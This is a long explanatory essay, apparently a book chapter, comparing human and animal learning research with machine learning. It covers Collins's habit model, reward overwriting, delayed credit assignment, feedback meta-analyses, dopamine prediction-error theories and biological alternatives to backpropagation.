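*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) analysed seven datasets from 594 people, including university students, children as young as eight, and patients with schizophrenia. In each block of the experiment, participants saw a new set of two to six familiar pictures, such as a cat and a cow, one at a time in mixed order. For each picture, one of three keys was correct. Participants had about a second and a half to press a key, and the screen then showed whether it was the right one. Each picture came up 10 to 15 times. In six datasets the feedback was always truthful, and the participants knew this.

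With three keys, anyone who remembers two different errors on the same picture can work out the correct key, as Tolman's argument implies. People learned almost as fast as possible with two or three pictures, but with six they learned gradually, and their learning curves looked like those of an RL model. Collins and others had therefore explained the results as a mixture of working memory, which handles what it can hold, and a slow RL process, which learns the rest.

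Collins tested that explanation by looking only at the trials on which people made mistakes. Each picture had two wrong keys. For each mistake, she counted how often the participant had already pressed that key for that picture, and how often they had pressed the other wrong key. Someone who learns from errors should avoid the key that has failed more often, so the wrong key they press now should be the one they have pressed less often before.

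This happened when there were few pictures. The difference shrank as the number of pictures grew, and in four of the five datasets that went up to six pictures, people's errors with six pictures no longer depended on their earlier errors. In two datasets, late in learning with many pictures, people tended to repeat whichever error they had already made more often. Random slips can't explain this, because enough slips to produce the pattern would have made overall accuracy much lower. People had stopped learning which keys were wrong, although they were still learning which were right.

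### Working memory and habit

The model that best fitted these results chooses each key partly from working memory and partly from habit:

P(key) = w × P_memory(key) + (1 − w) × P_habit(key)

The weight w is highest when all the pictures fit in working memory. For someone who can hold three pictures, going from three to six halves w.

Working memory stores a correct answer after a single trial. The next time the picture appears, the person almost always presses the right key, unless the memory has faded, which it does a little with every trial on another picture. People also use working memory to avoid a key that has just failed.

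The habit keeps a strength H for each combination of picture and key. When the participant presses a key, only the strength of that combination changes:

H_new = H + α(1 − H)

The learning rate α is small. Inside the brackets, Collins's habit formula has a 1 where the standard RL formula has the reward. The standard formula raises a key's value after a correct answer and lowers it after an error. With the constant 1, pressing a key makes the person more likely to press it again for that picture, whether or not it was right. The best-fitting version allows a smaller increase after an error.

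An example with invented settings shows why the data favoured such an odd rule. Suppose a participant who can hold three pictures has just pressed a wrong key for the first time. Let w be 0.9 when everything fits in memory, let the slow process have a learning rate of 0.05, and ignore forgetting. In a block of three pictures, the participant will repeat the error only about 5 per cent of the time, even if the slow process is the habit. In a block of six, w falls to 0.45 and the slow process matters much more:

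| Slow process | Chance of repeating the same error | Chance of making the other error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 14% | 43% |
| RL that ignores errors | 18% | 41% |
| Habit | 29% | 35% |

Even an RL process that ignores errors leaves a wide gap, because working memory still steers some choices away from the failed key. The gap closes only if something pulls the person back towards that key, as the habit does. Once the memory of the error fades, the habit can make the old error the more likely one.

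Mixtures with the habit predicted people's choices better than mixtures with RL in all seven datasets. Feedback was truthful in six, but in the seventh, 34 people got misleading feedback on 8 or 23 per cent of trials. The seventh result matters because RL is good at averaging over many outcomes, which is useful when single outcomes are unreliable.

Collins uses "RL" to mean a process that builds up an estimate of an action's value from reward prediction errors, and she claims that neither part of the model, working memory or habit, works this way. Her participants were clearly doing RL in the broader sense of learning from a score given to their own actions. Working memory responds to reward, but it has a small capacity and holds information only briefly, so it can learn a whole task only when the task is tiny. The habit has no such limits, but it doesn't track reward. On its own, it would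 lead a person to repeat whatever they happened to do first.

Together they learn well because working memory leads people to press rewarded keys often enough for the habit to form around them. Collins simulated this in a task where one of two options was rewarded more often, with a working memory that held only the latest outcome for each option. With the habit alone, choices stayed at chance, however much the reward rates differed. When working memory controlled half of the choices, the habit came to favour the better option, and more strongly the better it was, just as an RL process would. Most laboratory tasks offer only two options, so there is only one possible error and researchers cannot test which error people repeat. That may be why they mistook the habit for RL.

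These results fit poorly with Rothschild's suggestion that a single gradual, error-driven mechanism may account for much of human learning. In Collins's model, the gradual process works the same way whether the answer was right or wrong, and only a separate process that isn't gradual depends on correctness. The habit also has no counterpart in the methods used to train language models. The nearest equivalent would be to train a model on all its own answers, good and bad, which no developer would expect to improve it.

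### Overwriting instead of averaging

People also depart from the standard formula when rewards vary in size. In one common task, a participant repeatedly chooses among four options that each give between 1 and 100 points, and the amounts drift over time. According to the standard theory, people keep a running average for each option. If someone expects 50 points and gets 80, a learning rate of 0.3 raises the expectation to 59.

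Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, searched automatically for better models of this task. In their system, a language model writes and revises short computer programs that predict a participant's next choice. The system keeps the programs that predict well, then searches for simpler ones that predict nearly as well. By removing parts of the programs for the human data one at a time, the researchers found that the programs didn't need the usual error-driven average, which they had seemed at first to contain. They predicted as well when they replaced the chosen option's old value with the latest reward, so that a value of 50 became 80 after a reward of 80. The values of the other three options drifted towards the average of recent rewards.

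If overwriting occurs, a high reward on the last trial should make people stay with an option, but high rewards before that should make them switch. Overwriting erases those earlier rewards from the value of the option they chose, while the rewards still raise the values of the alternatives. The standard theory, averaging, instead predicts that recent high rewards encourage people to stay. Kasenberg and colleagues found that the last reward made people more likely to stay, and rewards from two to ten trials back made them more likely to leave.

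Some of the programs also had an unusual rule that leaving an option even once erased the tendency to repeat it. In the data, people who broke off a run of identical choices were more likely to go straight back the longer the run had been, up to about five choices. After longer runs, they were less likely to go back. The conventional model predicted that the chance would keep rising as runs got longer.

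Kasenberg and colleagues found both patterns by reanalysing existing data, and they describe their programs as hypotheses that still need testing in new experiments. The programs for other species were different. Those for fruit flies choosing between odours kept an error-driven rule, though with a learning rate that changed over time. So the standard formula may describe some animals better than it describes people.

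*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with data from 862 people on a task of this kind. The best conventional RL model the team could find correctly predicted 60.6 per cent of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Replacing the model's formula for combining the old value and the new reward with a neural network that could combine them in any way raised accuracy only to 60.8 per cent. Letting the model keep a richer memory of past rewards and choices raised it to 68.3 per cent, which was as good as an unrestricted neural network could do.

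The conventional model therefore fell short because it kept only one running number per option, which leaves out too much of what people remember. People were more likely to stay with an option that had given rewards of 60 and then 80 than with one that had given 100 and then 80, as if they expected a rise to continue. An average would favor the second option. Three researchers worked on both this study and Kasenberg and colleagues', so the two are not fully independent.

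### The case for keeping RL

Collins leaves open whether people have an RL process. Adding RL to her model of working memory and habit made the fit worse, but the model could still reproduce the pattern of errors. Other experiments have tested people without feedback some time after learning, when working memory could no longer help. Their choices depended on what they had learned slowly, as RL theory predicts. Much of the evidence for RL in people comes from recordings of dopamine cells and other brain signals rather than from choices.

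One possible defence is that people switch RL off when the feedback is always truthful, because they don't need it. Collins thinks this unlikely, because most researchers regard RL as something that runs in the background whether or not people want it to. A large set of experiments supports that view. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, had 504 people choose between two coloured options, drawn from a set of four, to win gold coins. The chance of winning a coin depended on the option's colour. The side of the screen it appeared on was random, and the experimenters told participants this. Half the participants heard a story in which the wind blows leaves to the left or right and a wizard buys them for their colour alone. All participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting.

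Reward still affected which side people chose. The researchers looked at trials where neither colour had appeared in the trial before, so the last outcome carried no information about the choice. In the version without the story, people chose the same side again 48 per cent of the time after winning a coin and 43 per cent after winning nothing. With the story, the figures were 47 and 44 per cent. The influence of a coin faded over the next two or three trials, as it would with a learning rate. A separate group of 158 people practised for three days. The tendency cost them money, but it did not weaken and if anything grew.

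These participants had no reason to hold the side in working memory, and a habit that strengthened every choice equally would have the same effect after a win as after a loss, so some automatic learning from reward seems likely. But the effect is only three to five percentage points, and the habit process in Collins's model could produce part of it if it strengthens choices less after failures, as her best model allows. Ben-Artzi and colleagues were not testing her model, and nobody has yet compared the two explanations on the same data.

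"Habit" is also a contested word. Researchers usually test whether an action is habitual by making its outcome worthless and seeing whether people keep doing it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that this test will mistake deliberate actions for habits if the outcome has not really lost its value. Collins inferred habit from patterns of errors instead of using such a test, so what she calls habit may differ from what other psychologists mean by the word.

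A larger limitation of all these tasks is that the correct answers are arbitrary. Nothing about a picture of a cat makes the left-hand key correct, so a participant can't work out the answer and learns from an error only that the key was wrong. Feedback is immediate and concerns a single key press. The tasks are a reasonable model of learning which switch controls which light, but a poor model of learning algebra, where a student who gets a wrong answer can look for the step that caused it.

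### When the reward comes late

Outside the laboratory, rewards often arrive after the person has done several other things. Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier (2026), in *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards*, studied this credit assignment problem in a task with 142 people. On each trial, participants chose between two of eight shapes. Four of the shapes gave points immediately, and the other four gave them two trials later. In one session the screen showed the immediate and delayed points separately. In the other it showed only their sum, so participants could not see how many points came from each choice.

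In their first session, people who started with separate figures picked the better shape 71 per cent of the time, and those who started with sums picked it 61 per cent of the time. Chance was 50 per cent. In the second session, after the groups had swapped, the scores were almost equal, at 65 per cent with sums and 64 per cent with separate figures. Starting with separate figures, which were clearer feedback, apparently helped people make sense of the sums later.

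The researchers also examined whether people chose a delayed shape again when it reappeared three trials after they had chosen it. With separate figures, a good result at the correct delay made them 21 to 30 percentage points more likely to do so than a bad one. A good result immediately after the choice raised the chance by 4 to 13 points, even though it was unrelated to the shape. With sums, the two effects were about equal, at 9 to 16 points for the correct result and 7 to 16 for the unrelated one.

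Maulhardt and colleagues compared two strategies that could explain this. One is an eligibility trace, a common method in RL, which credits the latest choice most for a reward and earlier choices progressively less. The other credits the current choice for the immediate points and the choice from two trials ago for the delayed points, skipping the one in between. A mixture of the two described people best, with more weight on the second strategy when the screen showed the immediate and delayed points separately.

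Unlike GRPO, which credits every token in an answer equally, people can use the structure of a task to decide which of their actions deserve credit. They did this much better when the feedback showed them the structure. When it didn't, they gave a lot of credit to their most recent actions, as Thorndike would have expected.

### Turning a goal into a reward

A person can also decide what counts as a reward, as when someone doing a crossword is pleased to fill in a word that has no value outside the puzzle. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) studied a simple form of this by asking participants to match six pictures to three keys. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a point. In others, participants saw two abstract images before each trial, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and a correct answer produced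 the goal image.

People learned from images that had meant nothing to them a few seconds earlier, but less well than from points. The 54 participants in the first experiment showed this gap even when the goal image stayed the same throughout a block (an effect of 0.41 standard deviations). They did worse still as the number of different goal images in the block rose from one to four, although they only ever needed to remember one at a time. They had little trouble recognising the goal image when it appeared, but had difficulty learning from it.

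In the second experiment, 51 people had simple shapes as goals. In some blocks, a single feature, such as being filled in, identified every goal. In others, participants had to consider shape, colour and filling together. The number of goals was the same, but accuracy was 0.54 standard deviations higher with the single-feature rule. Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold goals in working memory, which leaves less room for learning the task, and that with practice they reduce the goals to a simple rule they can apply automatically.

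The experimenters assigned these goals, so the results show how people turn a given goal into a reward, not how they choose a goal. Still, people have to use the same limited memory to judge an outcome and learn from it, whereas in REINFORCE, working out a complicated reward takes up none of the network's capacity.

### Advice that contradicts experience

People have usually been told something before they start learning by trial and error. Accurate advice helps them, and experimenters have used false advice to measure how strongly instructions compete with experience. Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to learn which symbol in each of three pairs was more likely to be correct. Before they started, they read on the screen that one symbol was the most likely of all to be correct, when in fact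 it was the worse one in its pair. The 103 people in the analysis then made 240 choices with feedback, but the false advice continued to bias their choices, as it had in several earlier studies.

Tardiff and colleagues compared models in which the advice distorts what people learn, for instance by making them discount bad results, with one in which it affects only their decisions. The decision model did best. In it, people learn roughly what the symbol is worth but add a fixed bonus to that value whenever they choose.

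False advice does not always have this effect. *Consider the Source*, a study of adolescents and adults, used four pairs of symbols and two pieces of false advice, and found no overall bias even among the adults. A likely reason is that the harder task left people less able to keep the advice in mind. If so, following an instruction depends on the same limited capacity as avoiding past errors in Collins's experiments. These studies, along with the people who kept favouring a side of the screen they knew was irrelevant, suggest that instructions and experience influence people partly separately, and that either can outweigh the other.

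### Marks, answers and explanations

In 1996 the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 measured effects of feedback on performance, from studies with more than 23,000 observations. On average, people who received feedback did 0.41 standard deviations better than people who did not, but in over a third of cases feedback made performance worse. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and towards the person, as praise and criticism can. Machine training has no equivalent effect, because a network has no self-image that a low score could threaten.

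In 2020, Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie pooled 435 studies of feedback in education and found a similar average effect, 0.48. The effect varied widely with the content of the feedback. Rewards and punishments that conveyed little about the task had an effect of 0.24, and corrections 0.46. Feedback that also dealt with how the student had approached the task and how to check the work had an effect of 0.99. These figures come from different studies with different students and tasks, so the content of the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

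A 2015 meta-analysis of computer-based lessons, by Fabienne van der Kleij and colleagues, divided feedback in nearly the same way as reinforcement learning researchers do. Evaluative feedback, which told students only whether they were right, had an effect size of 0.05, close to nothing. Instructive feedback, which gave them the correct answer, had an effect size of 0.32. Explanations had the largest effect, at 0.49, but they play no part in the basic updates of either pretraining or RL.

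People in the key-press experiments learned from right-or-wrong feedback alone, but they had three options and at least ten attempts at each picture. A student who answers a question once and hears that the answer is wrong still has to find the right one. This difference may explain why right-or-wrong marks had only a tiny effect.

### Wrong guesses that help

Guessing wrongly before seeing the correct answer can help people remember it. In 2009 Nate Kornell, Matthew Hays and Robert Bjork tested this with pairs of loosely related words, such as "whale" and "mammal". For some pairs, people saw the first word and tried to guess the second before the experimenters showed it to them. For others, they only read both words. Nearly all the guesses were wrong, but on a later test people remembered the pairs they had guessed wrongly better than the pairs they had only read. This was true even when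 they had spent as long reading a pair as they spent on guessing and reading combined.

Barbie Huelser and Janet Metcalfe found in 2012 that guessing helped only when the two words were related. This suggests that a wrong guess helps by bringing related knowledge to mind, to which the person can attach the answer. Their participants did not notice the benefit and believed they had learned more by reading.

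Here the popular comparison fails in an unexpected place. People gain something from committing themselves to a guess, while pretraining never tries one out.

The way people correct confident errors looks more like machine training. In 2001, Brady Butterfield and Metcalfe asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and then told them the correct answer. On a second test, people were more likely to have corrected the errors they had been most sure of. The pretraining update also makes its largest corrections to confident errors. If the earlier toy model had given "table" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the push against it would also have risen to 0.9.

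Surprise may explain the human result, since people pay more attention to an answer they did not expect, and this would fit the comparison with prediction error. But people also tend to be confident about subjects they know well, where the right answer is already half familiar and therefore easy to remember. In the equation, a confident error produces a large correction regardless of what else the model has learned about the subject.

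People also seem to remember their old answer after being corrected. Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh reported in 2011 that people were still more likely to have corrected their confident errors than their less confident ones a week later, but that when they forgot the right answer, they tended to repeat the errors they had been confident about. The pretraining update always lowers the probability of the wrong answers as it raises that of the right one, but a person can learn the right answer and still remember the wrong one.

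## What brain recordings show about error signals

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. The activity of these neurons became evidence for a reinforcement learning process in the brain because it resembles a quantity in a machine-learning algorithm called temporal-difference learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced the algorithm in the 1980s as an extension of the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

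### Temporal-difference learning

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event. Temporal-difference learning divides the trial into moments, or states, and gives each one a value V, the total reward the learner expects from then on. At each step the learner computes an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is any reward that arrives during the step. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The learner then changes V(current) by a fraction of δ. It can learn before the reward arrives, because a rise in its expectations also produces an error.

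Suppose a monkey waits, hears a tone, sees a light and then gets juice worth 1. Let γ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5. All values start at 0, and the value of waiting stays at 0 because the tone is rare and comes at unpredictable times.

| Trial | Error when the tone comes on | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
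| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On trial 1, only the juice produces an error, which raises the value of the light to 0.5. On trial 2, the light raises the monkey's expectations from 0 to 0.5. This increase is a positive error, and it raises the value of the tone to 0.25. By trial 3, the tone itself produces a positive error. After many trials, the tone produces the whole error and the juice produces none. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at the time it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

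### The 1997 finding

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared this algorithm with recordings from dopamine neurons in macaques. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived or when a cue predicted one. They did not respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come. The last row of the table shows this missing reward, with an error of −1.

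The match was impressive because nobody had designed the algorithm to fit dopamine neurons. Its inventors had drawn on studies of animal conditioning, so some likeness to animal behaviour was expected, but engineers had also used it to train a master-level backgammon program. Neuroscientists already suspected that dopamine affects how connections between neurons change, so the signal could plausibly drive learning.

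If blocking happens because the error is zero, an artificial error should make the animal learn about the added cue. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this by activating rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, in effect adding an error. The rats did learn about the added cue.

However, dopamine signals resemble the error signals of only one family of algorithms. Pretraining involves no reward. Some forms of RLHF train a network to estimate future reward at every token, but GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek's R1, has no such network, so in this respect dopamine neurons resemble the backgammon program more than R1.

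### A circuit that subtracts

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked in mice for the cells that do the subtraction. A drop of water sets off learning all over the brain, so they used a more limited signal instead. After one of two odours, they usually used light to activate dopamine fibres in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in learning about reward. With training, dopamine began to rise at that odour and to dip when the stimulation didn't come. These responses were about 5 per cent as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water. D1 neurons, a class of cells in the region, responded more and more to the odour but never to the dopamine itself, as one would expect of cells that represent value.

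The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons in untrained mice. The dopamine neurons responded mainly to changes in the stimulation, with a burst when it began and a dip when it ended. During steady stimulation, they settled below their normal firing rate. The formula also predicts this lower rate, because if value stays at V and no reward comes, the error is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is below 1. From these responses, Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second, which would make a reward one second away worth about half as much as an immediate one. Two earlier estimates from mice were 0.56 and about 0.9.

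They also checked the result with real water. When they silenced the region with a drug, the mice's dopamine neurons responded much more strongly to water that an odour had predicted, as if it were no longer expected, but no more strongly to water that came without warning. Kauê Costa, who was not involved in the work, pointed out in Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that the study measured facial movements and that an effect on the animals' choices would make the case stronger.

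### What the animal expects before the cue

The error at a cue depends on what the animal was expecting just before it. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, changed that expectation without changing the cue. Thirty mice learned that odour A led to water 75 per cent of the time. Some of them then also began to get water without warning on trials that had previously been blank. These mice licked less in anticipation after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell, even though the odour predicted water as reliably as before. Other mice got the same extra water, but a new odour came before it. Their licking after odour A did not change, and their dopamine response fell much less.

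The three-step example, where waiting had a value of 0, shows why. If juice might arrive at any moment during the wait, the value of waiting could rise to 0.4, and the error at the tone would drop from 1 to 0.6. Announcing the extra juice keeps the value of waiting lower, because the juice is then always at least a few seconds away during the wait.

Some temporal-difference models did not give this result. One that assigned no value to the wait predicted no change in either group, and one that assumed perfect timing predicted a similar fall in both. The best model assumed that mice are unsure whether the next trial is about to start and become more confident as time passes. The licking supported this assumption, because the mice that received unannounced water stopped licking after an odour that meant no water and then gradually started again. So the dopamine signal depends on the animal's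 beliefs about the task, meaning the probabilities it assigns to situations it can't observe directly. The researchers wrote this structure into the model by hand, but a small neural network that learned only from temporal-difference errors developed something similar.

### Looking back from the reward

Vijay Mohan Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, has proposed a different account. *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an essay from the laboratory published in The Transmitter, illustrates it with someone who becomes nauseous soon after eating at a new restaurant. That person had made no prediction about nausea that could be corrected. They look back for a likely cause, decide it was the restaurant and avoid it in future.

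Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, turned this idea into a model called ANCCR, pronounced "anchor". The animal learns how often the cue came before the reward, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often the reward follows the cue:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

If a mouse has heard a tone 30 times and had 20 rewards, 18 of them after the tone, ANCCR puts the chance that a tone leads to a reward at 0.9 × 20/30 = 0.6. A mouse that counted how many of the 30 tones led to a reward would get the same answer, but in ANCCR the mouse revises the 0.9, the share of rewards that followed the tone, only when a reward arrives. On this account, dopamine signals that something has happened whose cause is worth learning.

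The two theories usually predict similar dopamine signals, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the predictions differ. In one, mice new to the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average. A reward prediction error should be largest at first and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but the dopamine response grew. In another, the researchers stopped giving the reward after the cue. The mice soon stopped licking, yet their dopamine response to the cue remained well above zero long afterwards.

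They also lengthened the delay between cue and reward from 3 to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted the timing of their licking, but the dopamine response to the cue did not change significantly. With Campbell and colleagues' estimate of γ, the six extra seconds should have cut the cue's value to about 2 per cent of its previous level. Even with a γ of 0.9, it should have fallen by almost half.

But ANCCR doesn't reproduce the results of Qian and colleagues' experiment. They tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none produced the difference between the mice that got announced water and those that got unannounced water. Half of all rewards came after odour A in both groups, so a mouse looking back from a reward would find odour A equally often in either group.

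According to the essay in The Transmitter, temporal-difference learning has become a set of models, a different one for each experiment, which makes the theory hard to refute. Qian and colleagues' search for the right description of the waiting period is open to this criticism, but the criticism is weaker because a network found a similar description unaided. Campbell and colleagues' circuit doesn't settle whether the theory is right, either. Namboodiri told Mesa that the circuit does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves subtracting the value of the previous state from that of the current one.

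### Ten times the practice, no more learning

A later result from the same laboratory is harder to reconcile with learning one trial at a time. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a short tone and gave them sugar water about a second later. They varied the time between trials across groups and counted how many trials passed before the mice began to lick when they heard the tone.

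| Gap between trials | Trials needed to learn | Gap × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When the gaps between trials ranged from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, the mice needed about an hour and a half of training, whether they had 9 trials in that time or 176. The amount they learned from each reward was proportional to the time since the last one, so adding trials to a fixed period did not increase their learning. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with one-minute gaps and 3.6 trials with ten-minute gaps. The rule did not hold for one-hour gaps, where it predicted learning after 1.3 trials.

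Mice with long gaps also had fewer trials per day, so they may have been thirstier or found each reward more novel. Burke and colleagues therefore gave another group only six trials a day but kept the gaps at one minute. After 40 trials, these mice had learned no more than those that had 50 trials a day. In another group, the tone came every minute but led to sugar only half the time. These mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94, which suggests that the time between rewards matters, not the time between tones. They needed about as many tones as the mice that got sugar every time, so leaving out half the rewards had not slowed their learning. Experiments with mild shocks gave the same pattern.

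ANCCR predicts the proportional rule. If a mouse updates one of its estimates only at rewards and others continuously, each update at a reward must be larger when rewards are rare for the estimates to cover the same stretch of the past. The best temporal-difference model Burke and colleagues found needed more training time as the gaps grew. A version with a learning rate that increased with the gap came closer, but they consider this ad hoc because it doesn't follow from the theory.

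Gradient descent has no such rule, because neither the step size nor the gradient depends on how long ago the last example came. If engineers paused the computer for ten minutes between examples, the model would end up with the same parameters. The Rescorla-Wagner rule also ignores elapsed time. With a learning rate (αβ) of 0.2, one pairing raises a cue's strength from 0 to 0.2, while ten raise it to 0.89. In Burke and colleagues' mice, however, one pairing after ten minutes produced as much learning as ten pairings a minute apart.

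This affects comparisons of how much data animals and machines need. The number of examples largely determines how many corrections a network gets from one pass through its data, but it hardly affected how much these mice learned within a given period. The task was very simple, though, since the mice had to learn only that a tone comes before sugar. Burke and colleagues suspect that people need repetition to learn skills because skills involve fine distinctions or movements, but their experiments did not test that.

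So each laboratory has an experiment that the other's model fails to explain. Dudhabhate and Costa consider it one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience that dopamine signals can look very much like reward prediction errors. But they expect the standard theory to be substantially improved or abandoned. They note that many dopamine neurons don't show this pattern, and that dopamine contributes to learning that involves no reward. There is therefore much stronger evidence that dopamine signals resemble a machine's error signal than that the brain uses them the way the machine does.

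### Whether brains can do backpropagation

In the simplest version of the theory, dopamine carries the same signal to many cells, indicating whether events went better or worse than expected. Gradient descent instead requires a separate correction for each parameter. In deep networks, which have several layers, backpropagation computes these corrections.

A chain of three artificial neurons shows what this involves. The input is 1. The first connection has a strength of 0.5, so the middle neuron's activity is 0.5. The second connection has a strength of 2, so the output is 1. Suppose the right output is 2, and training measures the error as half the squared difference. The gradient for each connection is then:

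second connection: (output − target) × middle activity = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

first connection: (output − target) × strength of second connection × input = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

Both connections should become stronger, but the correction to the first depends on the strength of the second, which lies further along the chain. A computer can look up that strength. A real synapse, the junction between two neurons, passes signals mainly in one direction, and there is no obvious way for information about another synapse's strength to reach it. Many neuroscientists have therefore long thought that brains can't use backpropagation as engineers do.

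Another objection is about timing. A computer calculates the output, stores the activity of every neuron, and then works backwards. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* points out that neurons in the brain send signals up and down through its layers at the same time. Information about errors could therefore get mixed up with sensory information. Researchers have suggested ways to keep the two apart, such as sending them through different neurons, filtering them by their timing, or having the brain predict the unwanted signal and cancel it.

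Another suggestion is that a single neuron handles them in different places. Many neurons in the cortex have long branches, called dendrites, whose far ends receive feedback from other brain areas. In the theoretical study *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026), feedback to the dendrites triggers rapid bursts of firing, which change the connections between neurons. Simulated networks that worked this way learned to recognise complex images. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues had shown in 2016 that feedback connections need not match the forward connections exactly. In their simulations, errors travelled back through fixed random connections, and the forward connections gradually adapted until the feedback became useful.

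In 2024, Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues proposed prospective configuration, a larger departure from backpropagation. In backpropagation, the connections change first, and the neurons' activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and the connections then change to make that activity more likely next time.

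In the three-neuron chain, the output neuron would be held at the right answer, 2, while the middle neuron settled between 0.5, the value the input produces, and 1, the value that would produce the right output. If both mismatches count equally, it settles at 0.9. The first connection then changes by 0.4 and the second by 0.18, and each change depends only on activity at the two ends of that connection. The new output is 0.9 × 2.18, or about 1.96. The method doesn't remove every biological objection, because the middle neuron still needs feedback that reflects the strength of the second connection while it settles.

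Song and colleagues argue that their method, prospective configuration, interferes less with what the learner already knows than backpropagation does. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it has an injured ear and can't hear the water. Backpropagation would weaken connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect the smell less. With prospective configuration, other connections adjust to compensate, and the bear still expects to smell salmon. The researchers also reported that their method reproduced patterns from several learning experiments on people and rats better than backpropagation did.

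### Error signals for single neurons

All of these theories require some neurons to receive their own corrections. This is difficult to test because researchers usually do not know whether a given neuron should become more or less active for an animal to do better. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by setting each neuron's role themselves. They connected mice to a brain-computer interface and chose two groups of four or five neurons, intermixed in the cortex. More activity in one group brought the mouse closer to a reward, while more activity in the other took it further away.

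The signals in the dendrites had opposite signs depending on the neuron's role, whereas the two groups would have received the same signal if the brain sent every neuron the same message about success. The signals also predicted how each neuron's activity would change during learning. When the researchers disrupted them, the mice learned less well. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals* presented it as evidence that the brain uses individual feedback of the kind found in AI systems.

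That is a fair description, but it doesn't mean the brain uses backpropagation, because prospective configuration and several other methods also give each neuron its own signal. The experiment is evidence against theories in which all learning depends on a single signal broadcast to all neurons.

Dopamine signals may also be less uniform than the simplest theory assumes. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 40 mice were trained to turn a wheel according to whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. Thirty of them learned, typically in about 19 days. Some learned to recognise the pattern on only one side and made the opposite choice whenever they didn't see it there. These mice were as accurate as the others. But in one part of the striatum, the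 larger region that contains the nucleus accumbens, dopamine responded strongly only when the pattern appeared on the side they had learned to recognise, although patterns on both sides led to reward equally often.

A standard RL model with fixed descriptions of the situation could not explain this. A deep network trained by gradient-based RL could, if it had several teaching signals, each of which changed only some of its connections. It also reproduced how a mouse's early preference for left or right predicted its strategy weeks later. This is good evidence that such a network is a useful model of how mice learn, but something other than gradient descent could produce the same behaviour.

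### From mice to people

Nearly all of this evidence comes from animals. The 1997 recordings were from macaques and the blocking experiment used rats. The studies of the D1 circuit, beliefs about the task, ANCCR and signals to individual neurons all used mice, because this work depends on genetic changes and implants that researchers can't use in healthy people.

Human studies usually rely on brain scans, which measure blood flow over several seconds, not dopamine. In *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning*, a 2018 study of people learning how to relieve pain, activity in the amygdala and the putamen, which is part of the striatum, tracked temporal-difference errors. This correlation doesn't show that the error causes the learning. In 2006, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues came closer to showing causation by giving people drugs. Those who took a drug that increases dopamine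 learned to choose the more rewarding option more often than those who took one that blocks it, and the drugs also changed the size of the error signal in the striatum.

Researchers have measured dopamine directly in a few patients. In 2016 Kenneth Kishida and colleagues reported dopamine levels in 17 people with Parkinson's disease who played an investment game during brain surgery. Their dopamine reflected both the reward prediction error and how much better or worse they would have done with a different bet, so a good result could produce a weak signal in someone who had bet too little. The REINFORCE update does not compare the result with those of actions the model did not take.

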